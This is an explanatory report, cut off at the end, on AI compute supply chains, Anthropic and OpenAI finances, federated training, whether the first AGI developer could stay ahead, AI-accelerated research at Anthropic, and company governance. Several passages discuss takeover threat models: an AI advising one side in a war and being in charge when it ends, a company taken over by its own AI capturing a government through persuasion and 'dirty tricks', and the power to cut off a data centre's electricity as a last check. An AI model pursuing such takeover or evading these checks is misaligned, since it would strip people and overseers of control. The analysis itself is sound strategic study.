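To make the most advanced chips, manufacturers print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that do this. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make most of these chips. Its customers include Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, which design AI chips but do not manufacture them. A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's therefore still depends on TSMC and, indirectly, on ASML.

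AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI found that memory accounts for 63% of an AI chip's component costs, up from 52% in early 2024.

Developers have more choice among chip designers, although Nvidia's chips still provide most of the world's AI compute. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Its own software divides the work among them, which lowers costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

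Epoch AI estimates that a data centre that can draw one gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to run. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about as much as 1.5 million American homes use. No company dominates the world's electricity supply, but a data centre usually has to deal with the utility and grid operator that serve its site. In June 2026 American federal regulators ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that permits, lawsuits and equipment shortages could delay its power connections.

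Most of the capital has come from the five companies that own most of the compute. In June, Epoch AI projected that their investment would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026, which would force them to borrow or use savings. Lenders are already financing some of Anthropic's capacity. In these deals, a specially created company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom, which helps Google design its chips, guarantees the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom has announced another for $63 billion.

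### Low's case for an ecosystem

Hamish Low argued in a 2025 essay that AGI "will result from an ecosystem, not a single firm". He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one company's AI rapidly improves itself while the company's executives make nearly all the important decisions. Low accepts that progress could be fast, but he thinks the leading company, like any ordinary business, would still need other people's money, other companies' equipment and paying customers.

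Such a company spends more than it earns, so it has to raise money from investors repeatedly. Each time, its executives spend months on the effort, and outsiders learn something about its work. Low argues that suppliers of compute have even more leverage than investors, because chips are harder to obtain than money. A company can try to escape this leverage by building its own data centres, but then it needs new partners. OpenAI reduced its dependence on Microsoft through its Stargate project, but the project needed money from SoftBank, servers from Oracle and chips from TSMC.

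The other half of his argument concerns revenue. Once Netflix has paid for a series, another subscriber costs it very little, whereas a chatbot uses compute for every question it answers. Rivals also keep prices down, and most businesses need other firms to build products that fit a powerful model to their jobs. Low therefore expected revenue to be harder to earn than *AI 2027* assumed, and leading companies to devote more of their compute to customers. He quotes a review by Jack Wiseman, who pointed out that research output depends above all on research compute, which limits how many experiments researchers can run. Less revenue would mean less research compute, slower progress in AI and a later date for automating research.

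### Revenue and competition in 2026

Low was too pessimistic about revenue. The scenario relied on a forecast that OpenAI's revenue could reach $100 billion a year by mid-2027, and he thought this underestimated how hard it is to make money from AI. Rai's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $81 billion by 31 October 2026, up $10 billion in a month. Two more months of the same growth would take it past $100 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, so Anthropic may reach the forecast figure even if OpenAI does not.

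He was right that competition would push prices down. The forecast assumed that OpenAI could charge $20,000 a month for an AI researcher and $10,000 for a software engineer. In 2026 OpenAI cut its prices to win customers from Anthropic, and Anthropic cut the cost of a typical task by about 40% when it replaced Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5. Revenue still grew because customers bought much more. Hindustan Times reports that the number of organisations paying Anthropic $100,000 or more a year grew from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 within twelve months.

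Costs did not hold Anthropic back as Low had expected either. In the first half of 2025, it kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the compute to serve customers. A year later it kept 85 cents, or 66 after marketing and fees to companies that resell Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). OpenAI's large losses are closer to what Low described, though they include heavy spending on research as well as the cost of serving users.

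How companies divide their compute is the most direct test of his argument, and Anthropic's division is evidence against it. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic could have sold more, because customers wanted more compute than it had, but it still put most of its compute spending into building better models. OpenAI's figures are less clear. It gave research the larger share of its compute in 2024, then divided it about evenly between research and users in 2025.

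Low's description of Anthropic's dependence on others has held up much better. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute, offer Claude to their customers and develop competing models. Their cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they can see its prices and terms, and could favour their own models. Amazon and Google are also among its largest investors. OpenAI is in a similar position. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on leaked accounts.

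Anthropic's five largest supply deals with stated amounts bind it for years:

| Supplier | What it provides | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google-designed chips on five-year leases | About $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia chips, into 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027; so can SpaceXAI |
| Google | Its own chips, to 2033 | At least $114.5 billion | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
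| Amazon | Its own and other chips, to 2036 | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia chips, to 2033 | At least $44.9 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

Tom's Hardware estimates that these five deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is available. To pay for them and its other costs, Anthropic would have to raise its revenue well above its October rate. Low's economic brake could therefore still take effect if demand is lower than expected, though probably more through a sudden financial crisis at one company than through the steady pressure he described.

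### Dependence and control

Many firms can contribute to a system that only one of them controls. TSMC makes chips that Anthropic uses but has no say over what Anthropic trains on them, and the shares that the seven technology companies bought generally carry no voting rights. Suppliers can limit how much compute a developer gets, but this gives them only rough influence over how the developer uses it.

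Suppliers also compete with one another. If Google stopped supplying Anthropic, it would lose a customer worth more than $100 billion and damage its own investment of about $23 billion, while Amazon and Microsoft would have a strong incentive to fill the gap. Anthropic still could not replace so much capacity quickly, so it would have to take a threat from Google seriously. But suppliers would have much more power over a developer if they acted together, or if the firm making the demand were TSMC or ASML, which have no substitute.

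Competition may push companies to use AI mainly to improve AI, although Low hoped that commercial pressure would steer them away from this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that automating AI research is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Investors read the same document and offered to buy about seven times as many shares as were for sale. They may well want more compute to go to research, even if that reduces current revenue.

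A commenter on Low's essay objected that superintelligence might come from swarms of existing AI agents instead of ever larger training runs, and that a swarm would not need an ecosystem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof supports the first claim, but the agents that found it cost millions of dollars to run and used a model that OpenAI had trained on rented chips.

Low conceded that his argument increasingly breaks down once superintelligence exists. A company with such a system might earn all the money it needs, or find ways to do without some of its partners. How independent it could become depends on which partners it had to replace. ASML, TSMC and the memory makers determine how many new chips are made, but they cannot take back the ones already running. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. A company with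 a tenth of that capacity could run between 3 and 17 million agents without buying more chips.

The owners of the company's data centres would keep more leverage, because they could cut off the power. That protects the rest of the world only if the owners notice in time that something has changed and are willing to act against a very profitable customer. It offers no protection against a company like Google, which designs its own chips and owns its data centres. Suppliers and investors therefore limit a company most in the years before superintelligence, while it still needs new chips and money.

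### Pooling what none can afford

The stock market pools money that no single investor could provide, but a company decides how to use it. Universities and governments that want a say in the result could pool their chips instead, but ordinary training needs the chips close together because they exchange results over special high-speed cables after nearly every step, several times a minute or faster.

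Federated training reduces this traffic. A coordinator sends each site a copy of the same model, and each site trains its copy on its own data for a while. The sites then send back their updated weights, or only the changes, but not their data. The coordinator merges these into a new shared model and sends it out for another round.

The simplest way to merge the sites' changes is to average them. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and training raises it to 0.56 at one site and lowers it to 0.48 at another. The average is 0.52. If the first site has processed three times as much data, the coordinator may count its change three times as much, which makes the result 0.54. In general, if w is the old weight, Δₖ the change at site k and pₖ that site's share of the data, the new weight is w + Σ pₖΔₖ. The coordinator does this for every weight in the model.

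The copies must be merged often enough to stay similar, but each merge takes time. Between merges, each copy adapts to its own site's data, and averaging two good models that have drifted far apart can produce a bad one. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, which takes almost half an hour to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the sites wait for every exchange, merging after every few minutes of training would leave them idle most of the time.

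### Project Tapestry's first results

The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, is trying to build a frontier model in this way. LeCun, its chief science adviser, told the project's first planning workshop in May 2026 that no laboratory can or should train the world's foundation models alone, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry Workshop Report*. Under the plan, partners would share a base model, and each could adapt and keep its own copy. The project's engineers want to record every contribution, have people review it, and be able to undo one site's changes without discarding the others. They also hope partners will train on industrial, scientific and government data that those partners would never hand to a company.

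The first results came on 1 September 2026. Sites in India, Sydney, elsewhere in Australia and Virginia trained and tuned shared models in two trials, exchanging only weights. Merging the models less often saves network traffic, but AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports that halving the number of merges, with the same total amount of training, made the result about a third worse. That is a large loss in quality for the traffic saved, though the trial was small and early.

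Unequal hardware caused a different problem when BharatGen in India and Monash University in Australia trained a model together. BharatGen had more GPUs and a faster network, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from Monash. As a result, it benefited little from Monash's training. Making the faster site wait would fix this but leave its chips idle. When connections dropped, each site kept training with the latest update it had.

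In another part of the project, teams trained a model on material from particular cultures. In a press release of 1 October 2026, the AI Alliance presented this as a demonstration of cultural alignment with India and Vietnam. According to its own technical findings, however, the training changed how the model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use.

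The AI Alliance's blog listed no newer training results by 30 November. Tests of training across more than two sites were due between September and November, and the project planned to train a small model from scratch by the end of the year. It intends to start from an existing open-weight model until it has enough compute and data to train its own large base model, so its first useful systems will probably build on a training run that someone else paid for.

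Other groups have tried or proposed distributed training on a larger scale. *Orion-100B*, from the start-up Macrocosmos, describes pre-training a model with 100 billion weights across many different GPUs connected over a network. A plan published by EuroHPC JU, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, would train a model with 32 billion weights across several centres. It would match portions of data to each centre's hardware, which might avoid the trouble BharatGen and Monash had. But a method that works at 100 billion weights may need much more network traffic at a trillion, the size of the largest models today.

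Even if merging worked perfectly, Tapestry would not have enough chips. To match the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025, it would need about 128 partners, each with as much compute as BharatGen. If OpenAI's compute has quadrupled again in 2026, as Epoch AI expected in May, Tapestry would need more than 500. The chips exist, since about 29% of the world's AI compute belongs to owners outside the five largest, but most of that compute already has other uses. The AI Alliance plans a frontier-scale effort for the summer of 2027 at the earliest, and only if it can find the compute, data and money.

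## Whether the first to arrive can stay ahead

If the first company to build AGI could use it to extend its lead, rivals, suppliers and investors would have much less influence over the company. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that this could well happen. Later writers have disagreed about how large a lead it would take and whether anyone could keep one for long enough.

### Why a fast takeoff favours the front-runner

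A project with a decisive strategic advantage could dominate the world if it chose to. It could then form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single body that makes the most important decisions for the whole world. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises how he thought a project could reach that position.

He compared the length of the takeoff with the gap between rivals. In the technology races he looked at, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. Suppose a rival is four months behind. If the takeoff lasts six weeks, the leader finishes before the rival begins. If it lasts two years, the rival begins when the leader is a sixth of the way through, and their takeoffs mostly overlap. Even then, the leader may end up far ahead. If abilities double every month towards the end, a rival four months behind has a sixteenth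 of the leader's ability when the leader reaches superintelligence.

Bostrom expected the speed of improvement to depend on how much skilled effort goes into a system and how hard the system is to improve. At a point he called the crossover, the system begins to supply most of that effort, so each improvement helps produce the next. *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier reading group post, reports that he also expected improvement to become easier during the takeoff. He concluded that the takeoff would probably last years at most, and possibly only days, though he did not rule out decades. Grace pointed out that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is then improving about as fast as the leader.

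One member of the group cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires as a precedent, because a few hundred men with better technology had twice defeated millions. Others replied that the Spaniards owed much of their success to the diseases they brought and to local allies. Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster, answered years later that an AI could have local allies too. It might advise one side in a war between humans and be in charge when the war ended.

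### Innovating faster than everyone else

Hanson asked how one project could possibly innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Firms everywhere are already trying as hard as they can to innovate, and the world economy still takes about 15 years to double. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but this helps people outside the project too. If it keeps its discoveries secret, others cannot build on them, but the project gives up the income from selling them.

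Christiano made a similar objection in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He calculated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive, the equivalent of $10 trillion, to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this conceivable but unlikely. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, so it would need a smaller but still enormous increase, 200-fold, to reach the same amount.

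A commenter replied that a project would not need to outproduce the world if it could steal from others or take control of their armies. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let it rob them. He thought a sudden change in the value of resources was more realistic. If the ability to do AI research quickly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. That could only happen if most people didn't see the change coming. The demand for Anthropic's shares in November suggests that many investors have seen at least part of it coming.

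### Kokotajlo's case for a slow takeoff

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) accepted Christiano's forecast that the takeoff would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. It argued there was still at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

He began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships soon did the same to them. Applying Elo ratings to countries, he guessed that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910, enough to win about 90% of the time. He concluded that in the industrial era a country 30 years ahead of all others could have conquered them. He reasoned that a lead of three years should be enough if progress is 10 times faster, or about four months if it is 100 times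 faster, and that technology companies sometimes have leads of that size.

He answered Hanson that a leader does not have to innovate faster than the world, because it can use whatever the world makes public. Suppose there are 1,000 public innovations, the leader has 50 secret ones, and its nearest rival has 40. The leader can use more innovations than anyone else, even though the others together discover far more than it does.

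The leader would also have to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and spying to speed up nearly as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, but still needed four more years to build its own. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a single company would leak much less than a whole economy. The leader also would not have to sell its discoveries at once. DeepMind was then losing about $1 billion a year, and its parent company kept funding it.

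He thought rivals would find it hard to combine against the leader, because AI research depends on talented people talking face to face and is harder to share than traded goods. This part of the argument looks weaker now that research also depends on a lot of compute, which rivals could pool by contract.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

A few months later Kokotajlo noticed a mistake in his argument. He explains in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in unshared ideas with a lead measured in time. A lead in time is how long a rival would need to reach where the leader is now, so it depends on how fast the rival is moving.

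Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the leader and rival each gain 10 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If both speed up tenfold, the rival gains 100 ideas a year, and the leader's 30-idea lead shrinks to less than four months. If only the leader speeds up, it gains 100 ideas in the next year and the rival gains 10. The leader is then 120 ideas ahead, which is 12 years at the rival's pace.

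Leaks can undo most of this. The last two rows of the table assume that only the leader's own research speeds up, but that some of its new ideas reach the rival at once:

| What happens in the next year | Leader gains | Rival gains | Lead in ideas | Lead at rival's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 10 | 10 | 30 | 3 years |
| Everyone speeds up tenfold | 100 | 100 | 30 | 0.3 years |
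| Only the leader speeds up tenfold | 100 | 10 | 120 | 12 years |
| The same, but half the leader's new ideas leak | 100 | 60 | 70 | 1.2 years |
| The same, but 90% of them leak | 100 | 100 | 30 | 0.3 years |

Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. The projects behave this way if each speeds up only because of its own ideas. Public ideas are like a strong wind that pushes both cars at the same moment. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from the public supply, its lead in distance grows slightly, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

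The lead needed for dominance may shrink too. Kokotajlo assumes that a 30-year lead is enough at the old pace, which means the leader in the example needs 300 unshared ideas. It has 30. If everyone speeds up tenfold, it needs a lead of only three years but has 0.3, which is still a tenth of what it needs, so a general speed-up brings it no closer to dominance. If only the leader speeds up, it gains 90 ideas a year on its rival and reaches 300 after three years.

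Nobody knows whether 30 years is the right figure for AI. Kokotajlo based it on wars between countries that had already built the new ships and planes. One commenter pointed out that an AI company would still have to turn better software into weapons, factories or political influence. The same commenter suggested that ideas get harder to find as a field advances. If so, the leader may slow down while its rival is still finding the easier ones.

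Although Kokotajlo gave up part of his conclusion, he still thought a single company would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30% of the research that mattered at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

### How far apart luck would put them

Even if no team has an advantage, luck alone will give the first to finish some lead. Suppose n teams work independently and each takes T years on average. Suppose also that finishing times are exponentially distributed, which means that a team that has not yet finished is always equally likely to finish in the next month, however long it has been working. When the first team finishes, the other n − 1 are no closer to finishing than when they started, so the next one takes another T/(n − 1) years on average.

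If five teams each take an average of four years to reach AGI, the expected gap between the first and the second is one year. For n teams that take an average of T years each, the chance that the gap is longer than g years is e^(−g(n − 1)/T). With five teams, the gap therefore has a 22% chance of being less than three months and a 5% chance of being more than three years. With only two teams, the expected gap is four years.

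These gaps are long because the model treats AGI as a single discovery that can come at any time. If each of the five teams instead needed 100 discoveries in a row, and still took four years on average, the expected gap would be only about three months.

AI companies read the same papers, hire one another's staff and buy chips from the same few manufacturers, so a breakthrough or a shortage tends to affect several of them at once. One company's success also encourages others to spend more on the same approach, as OpenAI's o1 model did for DeepSeek. All this usually brings finishing times closer together. But the leader can attract the best researchers and the most money, and it might lobby for rules that slow its rivals.

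The formula also covers only the period until the second team finishes. By then, the first may have spent months using its AGI to do research at a speed nobody else can match. Whether one company can extend its lead therefore depends on whether AI speeds up research only for that company or also for its rivals.

### The speed-up in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, a company called OpenBrain pulls ahead of its rivals by training agents to do AI research. It uses its best agents internally before it sells anything as good, and each generation helps write the code and run the experiments for the next.

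AI 2027 is a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, runs 200,000 copies of an agent in the spring of 2027. The agent programs as well as the best human engineers and much faster, but it only quadruples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, because every experiment still needs compute and extra programming brings less and less benefit. By autumn OpenBrain has an agent that is better at AI research than any human, and progress is 50 times as fast as people alone could manage, or about a year of progress every week. At that speed, a two-month lead equals more than eight years of progress by human researchers alone. A Chinese rival steals the weights of an earlier model and stays close behind, but it has less compute.

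OpenBrain's advantage comes mostly from its own unreleased models, which are better researchers than anyone else has. It is in the position of the leader that speeds up alone, though not entirely alone, because of the theft and the work of other companies.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It examined test scores, compute and staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that the scores of Anthropic's models began rising about twice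 as fast around October 2025. These models include three internal ones that are better than any the public has seen.

METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research. On the simplest reading, that help alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found convincing. Many of the tests use tasks with clear answers, so the results may not carry over to messier work. Lorica adds that the estimated speed-up varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included.

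Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said its models had not reached the threshold, and in November it said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the speed-up several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

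### Whether the speed-up is private

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has agents that do research. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months.

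These figures do not show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving, so nobody can compare the two companies exactly. How much each company speeds up has a large effect on the lead. Suppose one company is three months ahead and then doubles its pace. If its rival does not speed up, then after a year the rival will need 15 months to reach the point the company has reached. It will need six months if it has sped up by half, and six weeks if it has also doubled its pace. In the autumn OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within weeks of each other, which fits the case where both companies double their pace much better than the case where only one speeds up.

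Researchers outside the leading companies may be gaining less. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examines seven public records of progress in algorithms, including the time needed to train a small language model and the strength of the chess program Stockfish. By August none showed a clear acceleration, and Stockfish was still gaining about 50 Elo points a year. Over the same period, the discovery of security flaws sped up sharply. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, 6 were found in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026.

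METR thinks it is plausible that the companies are finding better training algorithms and keeping them secret. Some, including Anthropic, also limit how much their public models help with improving those algorithms. But people may have spent far more on finding security flaws than on improving public algorithms, and METR says it does not fully understand why the two areas differ.

On this evidence, AI appears to be speeding up research mainly inside a few companies with their own frontier models. This should help them pull away from universities, small laboratories and anyone who relies on public models, but it gives none of these companies a clear advantage over the others.

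### Does compute set the pace?

One company would need much larger speed-ups to dominate, and a shortage of compute might prevent them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the real gain.

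Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated what eight times as much code might mean for research. He assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI does not help with the other half. A standard economic formula then gives 8^0.5, so each researcher gets about 2.8 times as much done. But progress also depends on compute for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher:

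speed-up in progress = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With the same compute, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress about 1.8 times as fast. This is close to what METR's later findings imply for AI's contribution, though Kwa's colleagues disagree about his assumptions, and AI may also write longer code than people do or code that nobody needed. Without more compute, researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace, and about 66 times as productive to reach the tenfold speed-up in the example of the two rivals.

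Human judgement is another limit. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research could go at most five times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. In the spring, the company also tested whether its models could choose the next step in a research problem. On 129 occasions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, a second Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion to be better 64% of the time. On 127 others, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time, so good researchers still had something to add at that point.

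Whether the acceleration can sustain itself matters even more. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep getting faster even if a company added no people or chips. They measure ability in points on Epoch AI's index. At present, a model gains about one point when its training algorithms become roughly 15% more efficient. In the past, efficiency has grown about as fast as the effort put into research. So the process can sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive; otherwise, each round of improvement is weaker than the last.

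The economists roughly estimate that each point actually raises productivity by 9%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which is about what 9% per point compounds to over 16 points. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make research more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would put the true value even further below the threshold. But they also believe that the benefit of each extra point is growing, so the value at the end of the period could be much higher than their average over more than a year.

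It is still unclear how badly a shortage of compute would slow automated research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily researchers' work can substitute for compute. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes another possible obstacle, which is that some of the most important innovations bring large benefits only in large training runs, so even brilliant automated researchers might be unable to find or use them without more chips.

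In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists write that the evidence for each of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. In its investigation at Anthropic, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

If compute sets the pace of research, no leading company has enough of it to pull far ahead of the others. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 46% more compute than Anthropic. That would make its research about 19% faster by Greenblatt's formula, if everything else were equal. If compute matters less, the company with the best automated researchers could gain a larger advantage, at least until its rivals had equally good ones. With rivals only a few months behind, it would have to speed up very suddenly to gain much before they caught up.

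### States and companies

Christiano thinks a state is much more likely than a company to pull ahead. In a reply that Kokotajlo quotes, he agrees that "it wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to get far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily. He expects such a lead to take less and less time to build if progress accelerates, but he does not expect a corporation to build one.

States have more ways to stay ahead than companies do. They can tax a whole economy, make several companies work together and stop rivals from buying chips. Differences in compute are also larger between countries than between the leading companies. If America's 16-fold advantage over China in training compute also applied to research compute, American research would be about 3.5 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, assuming equally productive researchers in both countries. Distillation and published research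 would reduce this advantage, as they do now.

RAND, an American research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a related possibility. A bloc of countries that leads in AGI could use it throughout its economy and invest the gains in better AI until others could no longer catch up, without having to win a war. But the bloc would have to put AI to work in millions of workplaces, which takes longer than improving a model in a data centre and gives other countries more time to respond.

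A company that got far ahead would also still be subject to its government's power. Bostrom expected powerful states to monitor such projects or take them over if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. The United States might have been able to dominate the world while it alone had the atomic bomb, but Grace pointed out that the small group that built it could hardly have done so.

Kokotajlo replies that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company using AI to take over the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than by fighting it. He usually assumes that the company's own AI has already taken over the company. Such a company would have to be better at persuasion and politics than the officials who are supposed to oversee it, for long enough to get what it wanted, but it would not need a 30-year lead over the rest of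 the world.

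## Who controls a system that one company builds

If a company builds the first AGI, it will own the weights, but some person or group will have to decide what to do with them. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to Mowshowitz, as well as a board, a trust, seven founders and many investors. Suppliers, customers and governments can put pressure on the company too. Each of these parties has its own lever:

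| Party | Main lever | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Decides what staff train and release | The board can dismiss the chief executive |
| Board | Appoints and dismisses the chief executive | Relies on managers for information and on staff to stay |
| Shareholders | Elect directors and provide new money | Many shares carry few votes or none |
| Staff | Can refuse, resign or alert outsiders | Must act in large numbers, and AI may replace them |
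| Cloud provider | Can cut off compute | Would lose a large customer and break contracts |
| Government | Can regulate, sue, buy or seize | Is slow and often knows little |
| Customers | Choose what to use the model for, and can leave | Need an equally good alternative |
| Anyone who can copy the weights | Can run the model without permission | Needs compute and does not get the next model |

A company's legal documents deal mainly with the chief executive, the board and the shareholders, but other people can also affect who controls it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days after most of the employees threatened to quit.

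### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote. On Friday 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

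By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, which included only one of the four directors who had dismissed him.

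The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and for a few days the dismissal stood. They lost because the staff could leave together for Microsoft, which could give them the chips and the legal rights to continue their work. The employees would probably have scattered among several companies if Microsoft had not made its offer. Microsoft needed them too, because it had a licence to OpenAI's technology but few people of its own who knew how to improve it. Altman's formal powers as chief executive did not help him, since he had already lost them.

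The same dispute might end differently at a company where AI agents do most of the work. A mass resignation would be a much weaker threat, and either the board or the chief executive might win, depending on who had the passwords needed to give the agents instructions.

### OpenAI's present structure

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the business, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Special rights let the Foundation appoint every director of the business and replace them at any time, regardless of the size of its stake.

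But seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the business, so the directors who are supposed to oversee the business are mostly overseeing themselves. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's safety committee. One of the seven was to leave the business's board within a year.

The safety committee has the clearest independent power. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the committee can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, under terms negotiated by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. On safety questions, directors of the business may not consider shareholders' financial interests. Jennings said that only the Foundation can appoint and remove directors, but Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, says that the Foundation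 is not the only one that can remove them. If so, a director could be removed against the Foundation's wishes, although only the Foundation could appoint a replacement.

These terms could also change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to loosen them if its structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

### What the listing changed at Anthropic

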